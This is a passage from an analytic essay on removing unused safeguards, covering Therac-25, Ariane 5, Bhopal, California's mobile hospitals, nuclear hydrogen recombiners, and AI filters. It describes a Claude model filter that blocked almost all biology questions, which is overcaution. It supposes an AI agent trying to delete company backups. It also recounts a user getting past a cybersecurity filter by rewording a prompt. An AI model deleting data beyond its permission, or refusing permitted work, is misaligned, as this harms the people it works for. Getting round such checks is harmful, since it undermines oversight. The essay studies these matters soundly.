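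In another experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

This study comes closest, of the behavioural studies here, to showing an error in individual judgement. A 40% risk on the next drive is still 40% after a lucky escape, and a rover facing that risk would survive three storms in a row about one time in five. Participants who doubted the 40% figure could reasonably have treated the rover's survival as evidence that the real risk was lower. That defence does not apply to their judgements of the mission manager, because luck is not evidence of the quality of a decision.

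The hypothetical company could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent's attempt to delete the backups gets past the check and fails only because a password has expired. The attempt should roughly double the engineers' estimate of how often the danger arises, just as a catch would. If the company records only another period without a loss, it would instead lower its estimate slightly and overlook the check's failure.

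*Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes how organisations can learn from repeated success to cut their safety margins. Engineers add these margins because they are unsure how a system will behave. When the system keeps working, the margins start to look wasteful, and managers trim them to save time or money. Each further success seems to justify the last cut, so the trimming can continue until something fails.

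The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke up in January 1986. By the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The chance of 24 successful flights is 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the flight record was only weak evidence for one estimate over the other.

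Starbuck and Milliken interpret one organisation's history, which cannot show how often success leads to overconfidence. Trimming margins is also a normal part of engineering. The first version of a machine is often heavier or more expensive than it needs to be, and successful use is evidence that some of the margin is unnecessary. The mistake is to rely on successes that never tested the margin being trimmed. For example, flights in mild weather provide little evidence of how a rocket's seals will behave near freezing.

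### Who gets the credit

People can also neglect protection because others do not reward them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county results in US presidential elections with federal disaster spending in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

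If that estimate is roughly right, voters as a group are making a costly error, because their votes encourage politicians to spend money in the less useful way. Individual voters may not know what the government has spent on preparation, since a flood that does little damage rarely makes the news. Politicians who want to be re-elected nevertheless have good reason to favour relief. The study is observational, however, and the next dollar of preparation might achieve less than the average one did.

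The manager who wants to remove the backup-deletion check is in a similar position. Suppose the manager removes it and changes jobs three years later. The company will have saved $12 million, which will appear in its accounts and perhaps in the manager's performance reviews. If the engineers' estimate of one catch in 100 years is right, the company will also have taken on an expected loss of about $300 million, but there is a 97% chance that the manager will leave before anything happens.

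## What happened when unused safeguards were removed?

Investigators and reporters have reconstructed several cases in which people chose to do without a safeguard before the kind of event it was designed for occurred. All four cases below are more complicated than someone removing a safeguard because it had never triggered. In one, the safeguard had been stopping a dangerous fault on an older machine, but the staff saw only blown fuses. In another, the safeguard had never acted, and it is still unclear how much its absence mattered.

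### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

The machine could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took an electron current about 100 times stronger, and a turntable had to move a target and a filter into the beam's path. If the beam was at X-ray strength while the turntable was set for electrons, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

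An interlock is a safeguard that prevents a machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that could keep the beam off. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which came from the older machines. Leveson and Turner say companies were increasingly deciding that hardware backups were not worth the expense, or were trusting software more than hardware. They don't attribute AECL's decision to the interlocks' record.

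AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 apparently left out software errors, on the assumption that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the rate of dangerous failures could still have been as high as one every 900 hours, by the rule of three.

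A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. Leveson and Turner explain that the software could miss a fast correction, leaving the turntable set for one treatment and the beam for the other. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated an underdose. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed a key to continue. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 his doctors had prescribed. The patient died five months later. The same fault killed another patient at the centre that spring.

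After these accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation centre, looked for the fault in his Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that the students were editing the settings in unusual ways that triggered the same software error. The protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, but the centre had in effect been recording these successful interventions as equipment trouble ever since it acquired the machine.

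Tracing one of those trips to its cause would have shown that the software could not safely work alone. The trips in Chicago may have come too late to influence the design of the Therac-25, which dates from the 1970s. But AECL could have examined unexplained shutdowns on its older machines before it began selling the new one in late 1982. It could also have kept the interlocks on the first Therac-25s and recorded each time they stopped something the software had allowed. That would have tested the software with real operators without putting patients at risk.

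AECL had further warnings once the machine was in use. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not install it then. The company could not reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch, and it claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason they had not recognised an overdose there.

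The regulator also wanted the machine to require a full reset after certain dose errors. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could continue without one from five to three. A compulsory reset would probably have spared the first Tyler patient a second exposure. The turntable device alone might not have helped him, because the turntable could be in a permitted position that did not match the beam.

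Frequent false alarms weakened the remaining protection. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator testified that her training led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible because there were "so many safety mechanisms". The redesign after the 1987 recall included an independent hardware shutdown.

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. This is a sensible default, but engineers who never made an exception would keep some interlocks that guard against dangers that no longer exist. An engineer who wants to remove an interlock should at least find out what it has been preventing.

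### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. It broke up because its guidance software tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It converted some measurements into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. A larger number causes an error, which stops the computer unless programmers have protected the conversion. The engineers identified seven variables that might cause this error. They protected only four, because they wanted the computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

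That reasoning was correct for Ariane 4. One of the three variables depended on horizontal velocity, and on Ariane 4's trajectory it could not reach the limit in the roughly 40 seconds that this part of the software ran after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. When the variable exceeded the limit, the backup guidance computer shut down. The main one, which ran identical software, failed less than a tenth of a second later. The flight computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and made the rocket swerve to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

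In the Ariane 5 case, the owners chose not to install a safeguard rather than removing one, but they relied on similar evidence, which was that the software had worked well on Ariane 4. A thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have shown whether Ariane 5 needed the protection, because no Ariane 4 flight could have triggered it.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals for the planned trajectory would have exposed the guidance system's failure before the flight. The project partners knew the trajectory but had agreed to leave it out of the system's specification. Engineers had also planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. Their reasons included the limited precision of the test signals and the belief that earlier tests had already qualified the units.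 The board accepted the technical points but thought the engineers should have sacrificed some precision to test the system as a whole.

A comment explaining why the code was left unprotected might also have helped. The board found no direct reference there to why the three variables were safe, and it said the amount of documentation had made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to see. If the engineers had written that the variable was safe only at Ariane 4's horizontal velocities, anyone reusing the software would have known what to check. Leveson and Turner recommend similar documentation so that engineers do not accidentally undo earlier safety decisions when they modify a system.

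The accident also shows the danger of keeping too much. The failed calculation aligned the guidance system before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it continued for a while so that the crew would not have to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more if the countdown paused late. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The board presumed that the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked. Switching it off at lift-off would have prevented the accident, even without any extra protection.

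The shutdown that disabled both guidance computers was itself a safeguard. Its designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults, and for those it makes sense to stop the faulty computer and switch to its backup. Because both computers had a design error, the safeguard turned off two computers with working hardware. The board recommended that guidance computers keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of stopping.

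### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the methyl isocyanate inside. The tank released about 40 tonnes of toxic gas, which killed thousands of people. How the water got in is still disputed.

The plant had several safeguards for this chemical. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep it cold, which slows any reaction. A scrubber was supposed to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda, and a flare tower could burn it. That night the refrigeration unit was off, the scrubber was on standby and the flare was out of service.

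The reasons differed for each safeguard, although people often describe all of this as cost-cutting. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, largely to save money, but it was not an unused safeguard, since it acted continuously while it was running. The flare was unavailable because a corroded pipe was waiting to be replaced, which was a failure of maintenance. Only the scrubber's case resembled a decision that a safeguard was no longer needed. The plant had stopped producing methyl isocyanate that autumn, which made the scrubber seem less necessary, but the danger remained because the tanks were still full of the chemical.

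These decisions called for different evidence. For the refrigeration, managers needed to compare the saving with the loss that refrigeration might prevent. For the scrubber, they could have seen from the plant's inventory that a release was still possible. For the flare, they needed a repair deadline and a limit on how much of the chemical the plant could hold until then. A single list of everything out of service would have helped with all three, because losing one safeguard is easier to tolerate if the others work.

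It is uncertain how much the safeguards would have helped. The scrubber and flare were probably too small to handle the whole release, even in perfect condition. Refrigeration might have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time. As with the fuel switch at Buncefield, merely having the equipment on site provided no protection.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006 California prepared for a bird flu outbreak. Good Morning America reports that the state spent $200 million on a stockpile that included 50 million masks, 2,400 portable breathing machines and three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each. The hospitals cost $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. They consisted of tents and medical equipment that workers could set up in less than three days.

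By 2011 California had a new governor, Jerry Brown, and a $26 billion deficit. The state's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011), a budget document, records a cut of $1.727 million a year in funding to store and maintain the hospitals. The Los Angeles Times, quoted in Common Dreams (2020), reported that the state defunded them "before they'd ever been used". The deficit was the main reason for the cut, though the lack of use probably made the hospitals easier to cut.

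The state saved about 9% of the purchase price each year, so it needed more than ten years to save what it had spent on the hospitals. By the time the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in early 2020, it had saved no more than about $15.5 million. The $18.3 million purchase price was gone whether or not the state kept the hospitals, so this shortfall doesn't show that the cut was foolish. The price matters mainly as an indication of what replacing the hospitals would cost. Bonnie Lowenthal, a state legislator, warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) that without maintenance the hospitals would be practically useless in a disaster.

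It is better to compare the upkeep with the likely benefit. If the state needed the hospitals once every 50 years, it would pay about $86 million in upkeep for each use, or $144,000 per bed. That could be a good bargain after an earthquake that destroyed several hospitals, but a poor one during a bad flu season, when existing hospitals might find room.

Lowenthal proposed keeping the mobile hospitals for at least another year while the state weighed the costs and benefits more fully. That would have cost about 1/15,000 of the deficit. Legislators hear such arguments about every small programme, and many small items can add up to a large deficit. But she also had specific evidence of need that did not depend on whether the mobile hospitals had been used yet. Three-quarters of California's hospitals were in earthquake zones, and officials had identified nearly 600 hospital buildings at real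 risk of collapse.

According to California Healthline, state officials also considered options between keeping everything and abandoning it, including smaller warehouses and a set-up time of five to seven days. The manufacturer might also continue to waive its $1 million annual fee if it could lease two of the three hospitals to other governments. For two years officials kept the programme going with whatever money they could find. Its director told legislators that this could not continue beyond June 2013, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013), although some federal funding then provided a short-term solution. A later bill to fund mobile hospitals, the California Legislature's *AB 1827* (2016), failed in committee.

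In March 2020 the state had to act quickly. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced $30 million to lease and operate two hospitals and $8.6 million for ventilators and infusion pumps (*Governor Newsom Takes Action to Strengthen California's Health Care Delivery System*, 2020). The cut had saved $1.7 million a year, so these sums seem to show that it was a mistake.

Later events make that less clear. Thompson reports in *California Learns Costly Pandemic Lesson About Hospitals* that California spent nearly $200 million on extra care sites that provided little help during its worst surge. In MarketBeat's copy of the report (2021), a nurses' representative said hospitals coped because the state relaxed its staffing ratios and they brought in temporary workers. A state official concluded that it was better to work with existing hospitals than to set up separate ones. Three tent hospitals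 would probably have faced the same staff shortage.

Some of the equipment might still have been valuable. According to a California account published by ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies, struggling hospitals each put up three to six tents, which at times nearly doubled their emergency departments' space. The state also had to buy hundreds of beds, along with ventilators and other equipment. The ventilator shortage was less severe than officials had feared, at least for a time, since California sent ventilators to other states, according to the National Guard.

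The case for the masks was much stronger, and the state had evidence of it before 2011. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, California distributed 7.3 million masks from its stockpile to 27 counties, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009). The state's hospitals had to ration masks in 2020, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Watchdog Q&A*. If the state had judged the stockpile item by item, it would have distinguished the masks, which a recent pandemic had shown to be necessary, from the tent hospitals, whose usefulness depended on finding staff.

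Testing that dependence could have changed the decision about the hospitals in either direction. Medical teams had practised with a mobile field hospital, and its manufacturer quotes a participant who called the exercise outstanding (BLU-MED, 2015). But an exercise with volunteer teams on an ordinary day doesn't show who would be free when every hospital is short of nurses. The state did keep a register of volunteers, partly to staff the mobile hospitals. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee considered using federal money to extend the register in the same budget that cut the hospitals' upkeep.

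*Brown's Decision on Funding Medical Supplies Understandable at the Time, Not Later*, published on the opinion site Fox and Hounds Daily, excuses the cut made during the deficit but not the failure to reverse it when money returned. The distinction is fair because a temporary shortage had led to a permanent cut. A scheduled review would have forced someone to justify the cut again.

California has since rebuilt its supplies. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that many health facilities must now hold a 45-day supply of protective equipment. The state has also begun cutting again, taking nearly $40 million over four years from a $175 million disaster stockpile budget, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*. Those cuts could be reasonable if the state bought more during the pandemic than it now needs.

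### Which of them had really been idle

| Safeguard | Had it acted before? | Why its owners did without it | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac interlocks | Yes, but staff saw only blown fuses | Trust in software, and perhaps expense | Causes of shutdowns on older machines |
| Ariane overflow protection | No, since Ariane 4 could not produce a demand | To save computer capacity | A simulation of Ariane 5's trajectory |
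| Bhopal refrigeration | Yes, continuously | Cost | The saving against the possible loss |
| Bhopal scrubber | Yes, during production | Production had stopped | How much chemical remained in the tanks |
| California's mobile hospitals | No | Budget deficit | Earthquake risk and availability of staff |
| California's masks | Yes, in 2009 | Budget deficit | The state's own distribution records |

Only the mobile hospitals sat idle until they were cut, and the evidence that losing them did harm is weaker than in most of the other cases. The masks and the Therac interlocks had already proved useful, so a careful review of their past use would have favoured keeping them. For the interlocks, reviewers would have had to investigate triggers that looked like faults.

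The most damaging mistake on Ariane 5 was assuming that conditions had not changed, which led engineers to apply a limit from Ariane 4 to the new rocket. AECL made a related mistake when it moved software from machines with interlocks to one that lacked many of them. The software's good record on the older machines was partly due to the interlocks.

### Removals that leave no report

These cases became well known because something went wrong. When an organisation removes a safeguard and nothing happens, there is usually no investigation and often no public record. The well-argued removal of hydrogen recombiners from American reactors left regulatory documents, but a company that drops a useless approval step leaves researchers almost nothing to find.

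The cases therefore show how removing a safeguard can go wrong, but not how often it does. Four bad outcomes would be a failure rate of 0.4% if organisations had removed 1,000 safeguards of this kind, but 50% if they had removed only eight. A researcher who had only the four accident reports could not tell which rate was correct.

Missing reports can also make removal look safer than it is. Leveson and Turner cite a GAO study that found the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. The agency apparently did not learn of the first known Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia, until after the accidents in Tyler. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents and that only partial information about the software's development came out. If medical regulators hear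 of only one harmful removal in 100, four known cases could mean there were 400 in total.

Removing a safeguard can be very dangerous even if most owners never have an accident. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, and the six known overdoses happened at four clinics. At the other seven sites, staff who judged the machine by their own experience would have concluded that it was safe without the older interlocks.

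Accident reports are also biased because investigators start with a loss and work backwards. At a large plant they will nearly always find some safeguard that was missing or broken. To learn how well such a fault predicts accidents, they would also have to inspect similar plants that had no accident. If half of those plants also had a scrubber on standby, as Bhopal did, a standby scrubber would be a poor predictor of disaster, even though it could still have made the Bhopal release worse.

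Estimating how often removing a safeguard leads to harm requires listing the removals before their outcomes are known and following all of them. A company can do this for its own safeguards by recording what it removed, when and why, then checking for harm at fixed dates. If it removed 200 and found no harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at 1.5% per removal. But most of the 200 would probably be minor controls, such as a second signature on refunds, so the result would be weak evidence about removing a check that protects $10 billion of data.

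## When is it right to remove or loosen a safeguard?

The Therac-25 and Bhopal accidents are reasons to be careful about removing safeguards, but never removing one would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. Even a safeguard that never triggers can expose maintenance workers to harm, distract operators in an emergency or introduce a fault of its own, as the shutdown logic on Ariane 5 did. It also uses money that might do more good elsewhere. For instance, the hypothetical company might do better to spend its $4 million a year on an offline copy of its data.

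### False alarms and workarounds

Safeguards can also trigger too often and block harmless work. The technology writer Mike Loukides had a Claude program that read about a dozen technology sites every day and summarised the news. After a couple of months it stopped working because a safeguard on one of Anthropic's models had flagged it as possible cybersecurity work. The cause was apparently the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in Claude's own description of one of the sites. After Loukides changed the wording, the program ran again, but only in a new session. The old session answered every request with the same error message.

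This is one anecdote about a minor task, but it shows how people learn to evade a safeguard that raises false alarms. Loukides got past this one by rewording a description, and he found that two other models would do the task without flagging it. An honest user who learns to do this may also do it when the alarm is real.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had likewise switched off its permission requests at some point by June 2026, or had chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. About half had written their own rules to allow certain commands automatically, and many of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything.

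A stricter safeguard can provide less protection than a looser one if people switch it off more often. Suppose a strict check stops 95% of dangerous commands when it is on, but people switch it off in 25% of sessions. It then stops about 71% overall. A looser check that stops 85% when it is on, and that people switch off in only 5% of sessions, would stop about 81%.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

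Suppose the company uses a general filter to read all ten million commands that its agents issue each year. The filter catches 99% of attempts to delete the backups and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless commands, the false alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its own filter. If the agents attempt the deletion once a century, only one command in a billion is a real attempt. Let p be that proportion, c the chance that the filter catches a real attempt, and f the chance that it flags a harmless command. By Bayes' rule,

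share of alarms that are real = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

With these figures, about one alarm in four million is real. The table shows how much a lower false alarm rate would help.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a year | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 years | 1 |

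For half of its alarms to be real, the filter could flag only one harmless command in a billion. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take three billion harmless commands without a false alarm, or 300 years of the company's traffic.

A safeguard can be worth keeping even if nearly all its alarms are false. At $50 each, four million false alarms cost $200 million, far less than the $10 billion loss that one real catch prevents. The bigger problem is that people may stop reading the alarms. Suppose an engineer has to confirm every block and refuses only 13.6% of the real attempts, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study. The filter and the engineer together would stop about 13% of attempts instead of 99%, and the filter would be worth about $13 million a year instead of $99 million.

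One remedy is to narrow the check to the 1,000 or so commands a year that touch the backups. One in 100,000 of those is a real attempt, and a 0.4% false alarm rate produces four false alarms a year, few enough for an engineer to investigate properly. But the company would have to be confident that it had found every route to the backups.

### Hydrogen recombiners

The removal of hydrogen recombiners from American nuclear plants is unusually well documented. When a reactor core overheats, the zirconium tubes around the fuel react with steam and release hydrogen, which can explode. A recombiner combines the hydrogen with oxygen to make water.

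The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) explains why the agency stopped requiring hydrogen recombiners. The agency's original 1978 rule covered an accident in which up to 5% of the fuel cladding reacted. About 45% reacted at Three Mile Island the following year. The NRC then added several requirements, including recombiners at many plants, but these were still meant for the smaller accident.

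Later research found that the smaller accident would not produce enough hydrogen to break the containment, the strong structure around the reactor. In a severe accident, the recombiners would be ineffective for the first 24 hours, because there would be either too much hydrogen for them to handle or, in plants that fill the containment with nitrogen, too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn.

Recombiners might still help at the nitrogen-filled plants several days into an accident, because radiation slowly splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* estimated the maximum benefit by assuming the equipment would work perfectly. On that assumption, recombiners would reduce the combined radiation dose to people within 50 miles by an average of 0.82 person-rem a year. The agency valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000 and discounted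 the benefit over 35 years, which gave about $21,300 per plant.

| Effect of removing recombiners from a nitrogen-filled plant | Value over 35 years |
|---|---|
| Greater radiation risk to the public | −$21,300 |
| Greater risk to property outside the plant | −$1,300 |
| Less radiation exposure for maintenance workers | +$23,000 |
| Savings on operation and maintenance | +$470,000 |
| Cost of making the change | −$32,500 |

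On these figures, the workers' lower exposure slightly outweighs the added risk to the public. The estimate for workers is rough and applies only where the recombiners are inside the containment. Even leaving out worker exposure, the recombiners' safety benefit would have to be nearly 20 times larger to justify their cost. The agency's staff also agreed with a petitioner that starting and monitoring recombiners could distract operators from more urgent work early in an accident.

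Nuclear risk estimates have been badly wrong before. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which reviews a history of the subject, recounts that in 1974 officials put the odds of a significant meltdown below one in a million. The next year, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant. But the case against recombiners depended more on what they could do during an accident than on how often accidents happen. Even if severe accidents were ten times as likely as the agency assumed, the recombiners would not have been worth their cost.

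The NRC kept the safeguards that its analysis showed to be important. Plants with nitrogen-filled containments had to keep the nitrogen, and two other types of plant had to keep their igniters, which burn off hydrogen before much of it can build up. The agency rejected the petitioner's request to drop hydrogen monitors and still required them at all plants, but it now allowed commercial models. It had also tried the change at one plant first, by exempting San Onofre in 1999.

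The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended approving the rule, and the agency's *Commission Voting Record* (2003) shows that all three commissioners voted for it. One of them, Edward McGaffigan, also wanted more protection for the plants with igniters, because the igniters needed mains power and would not work in a blackout. A citizens' group that opposed the whole rule had raised the same problem. It was right about the igniters, although its general objection to removing recombiners was weak. The agency dealt with the igniter problem separately, and by 2007 the affected plants had committed to providing backup power.

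### Whether Fukushima changed the assessment

In March 2011, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The New York Times' *U.S. Dropped Nuclear Rule Meant to Avert Hydrogen Explosions* quoted Paul Blanch, who had helped install hydrogen recombiners at a Connecticut plant, as saying that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission had "gutted the rule" to save the industry money.

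The equipment that American plants had given up would probably not have prevented those explosions. Fukushima's containments were filled with nitrogen, and the hydrogen exploded after leaking into the surrounding buildings, where it mixed with air. There would also have been far too much hydrogen for the equipment to handle. In simulations of a long blackout at a similar American plant, reported in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020), 62% to 90% of the cladding reacted, at least 12 times the amount in the 1978 rule.

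Fukushima did disprove a different assumption, that nitrogen solved the hydrogen problem at plants of this kind. *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Research Council, 2014) says experts had widely believed this, and concludes that operators also need to keep the containment from failing, which requires a safe way to vent the gas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered these plants to install vents that work during a severe accident, and its new rules on blackouts reinforced the backup power for igniters at other plants.

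The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Closure of Tier 3 Recommendations 5.2 and 6* reproduces a 2015 warning from the agency's advisory committee that hydrogen might escape through damaged seals while the pressure was still too low for operators to open the vents. The staff replied that pumping in water would keep the seals cool enough to hold, which depends on the pumping succeeding. They accepted that extra hydrogen equipment could help if the pumping failed, but judged the benefit too small to require the equipment. In 2020 the agency also rejected a 2011 petition for stricter rules from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

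Other countries have made a different choice. In 2001 France ordered its plants to install passive recombiners, which need no outside power, with about 40 at each plant to cope with a severe accident. American regulators attributed the difference to French assumptions about how hydrogen builds up and ignites, and to different standards for containments. But not all critics of the NRC favour recombiners, and NRDC's *U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulators Ignore Severe Accident Hydrogen Explosion Risks* calls for a reassessment of whether the passive type is safe. The 2003 analysis justified removing small recombiners, but it does not show whether larger ones would be worth installing.

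### Manual approval in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code to approve the agent's actions one by one. Their new sessions start in auto mode, where a filter checks the actions instead. Anthropic supported the change by pointing out that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

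The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The planted-command study is better evidence because it tested people and the filter on commands known to be dangerous. In sessions without permission requests, the filter can only add protection. But some users who run such sessions may never get it, because Anthropic does not override a default that a user has chosen. It may ask once whether the user wants to switch.

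Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real use. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model rated the harm and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was something like deleting rows from a live database.

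These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show which mode causes more harm overall. In the example below, only the two percentages are real.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. The real numbers could just as easily favour auto mode by more than the percentages suggest. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users chose their own mode. A fairer test would assign modes at random and count harm per completed task.

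The change also benefits customers. Anthropic found that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps too, although its published figures covered only Claude Code.

Users can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and administrators can disable auto mode for a whole organisation. The program automatically returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

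Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems is sensible, given how much the filter missed in Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests. It is also practical if such changes are rare. If the hypothetical company reviewed 1,000 commands a year that touch the backups, it would review about four each working day. The company should enforce that review with a rule, because an engineer who no longer sees permission requests may not notice when an agent moves from routine work to the backups.

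### Fable 5's biology filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of a broad set of tasks, mostly science questions, were sent to another model.

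Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original filter as a way to release the model without waiting weeks or months for a more precise one. Anthropic had found in testing that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocking too much was a reasonable temporary choice, since most users did not need help with biology and the company was already working on a replacement.

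In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted requests, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter on new examples. It then checked that the filter still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. In its tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

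Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now get through. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers cannot yet use it for much of their work. Anthropic also kept the safeguard on some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* calls the change "a rewrite, not a removal", but finds its timing striking because scientists had recently used AI to design working viruses.

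Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the new filter misses, and we can't work that out from the 85% figure. Suppose the old filter diverted 100,000 requests, ten of them from people seeking help with a weapon, and the new one diverts 15,000. If the new filter released only harmless requests, those 15,000 would still include all ten dangerous ones. If it released 85% of requests at random, they would include only one or two. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by running both filters on the same large set of dangerous requests and publishing how many the old one caught but the new one missed.

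People do make such requests. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five biological cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report, all involving scientists. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company blocked them, and Gounder points out that it did so voluntarily, with no legal safeguards behind it. Because these users were scientists, the cases support keeping the restrictions on professional research. They are weaker evidence for refusing to answer a patient's question about a blood test, though someone could disguise a dangerous request as an innocent one.

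### What the sound removals have in common

The best evidence in these cases came from studying the danger and what the safeguard could do about it. The NRC dropped recombiners because it calculated how much hydrogen an accident would produce and found that they could not handle it, not because they had sat idle. Anthropic's approval figures became persuasive only after the test with planted commands showed that people were approving dangerous actions.

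The owners also gave evidence that something else would provide the same protection, or that the protection was not worth having. This evidence was strong for recombiners and fairly good for obvious dangers in Claude Code, but it is incomplete for the biology filter without a miss rate.

Being able to restore a safeguard matters most when the evidence for removing it is uncertain. A Claude Code user can restore manual approval immediately. A nuclear plant that has scrapped its recombiners cannot quickly replace them, but it has less need to, because they would have done so little. Anthropic could presumably restore the broader biology filter quickly, but it could not take back an answer that had already helped someone build a weapon, so being able to reverse the decision is a poor substitute for first measuring what a narrower filter misses.

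To support the manager's proposal, the company could remove the agents' permission to delete backups, then send test deletion commands by every known route to confirm that the permissions alone stop them. For the next few months, the backup-deletion check could log commands without blocking them, and the company could turn blocking back on if a real attempt got past the permissions.

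## How should an AI lab justify keeping a safeguard that has never triggered?

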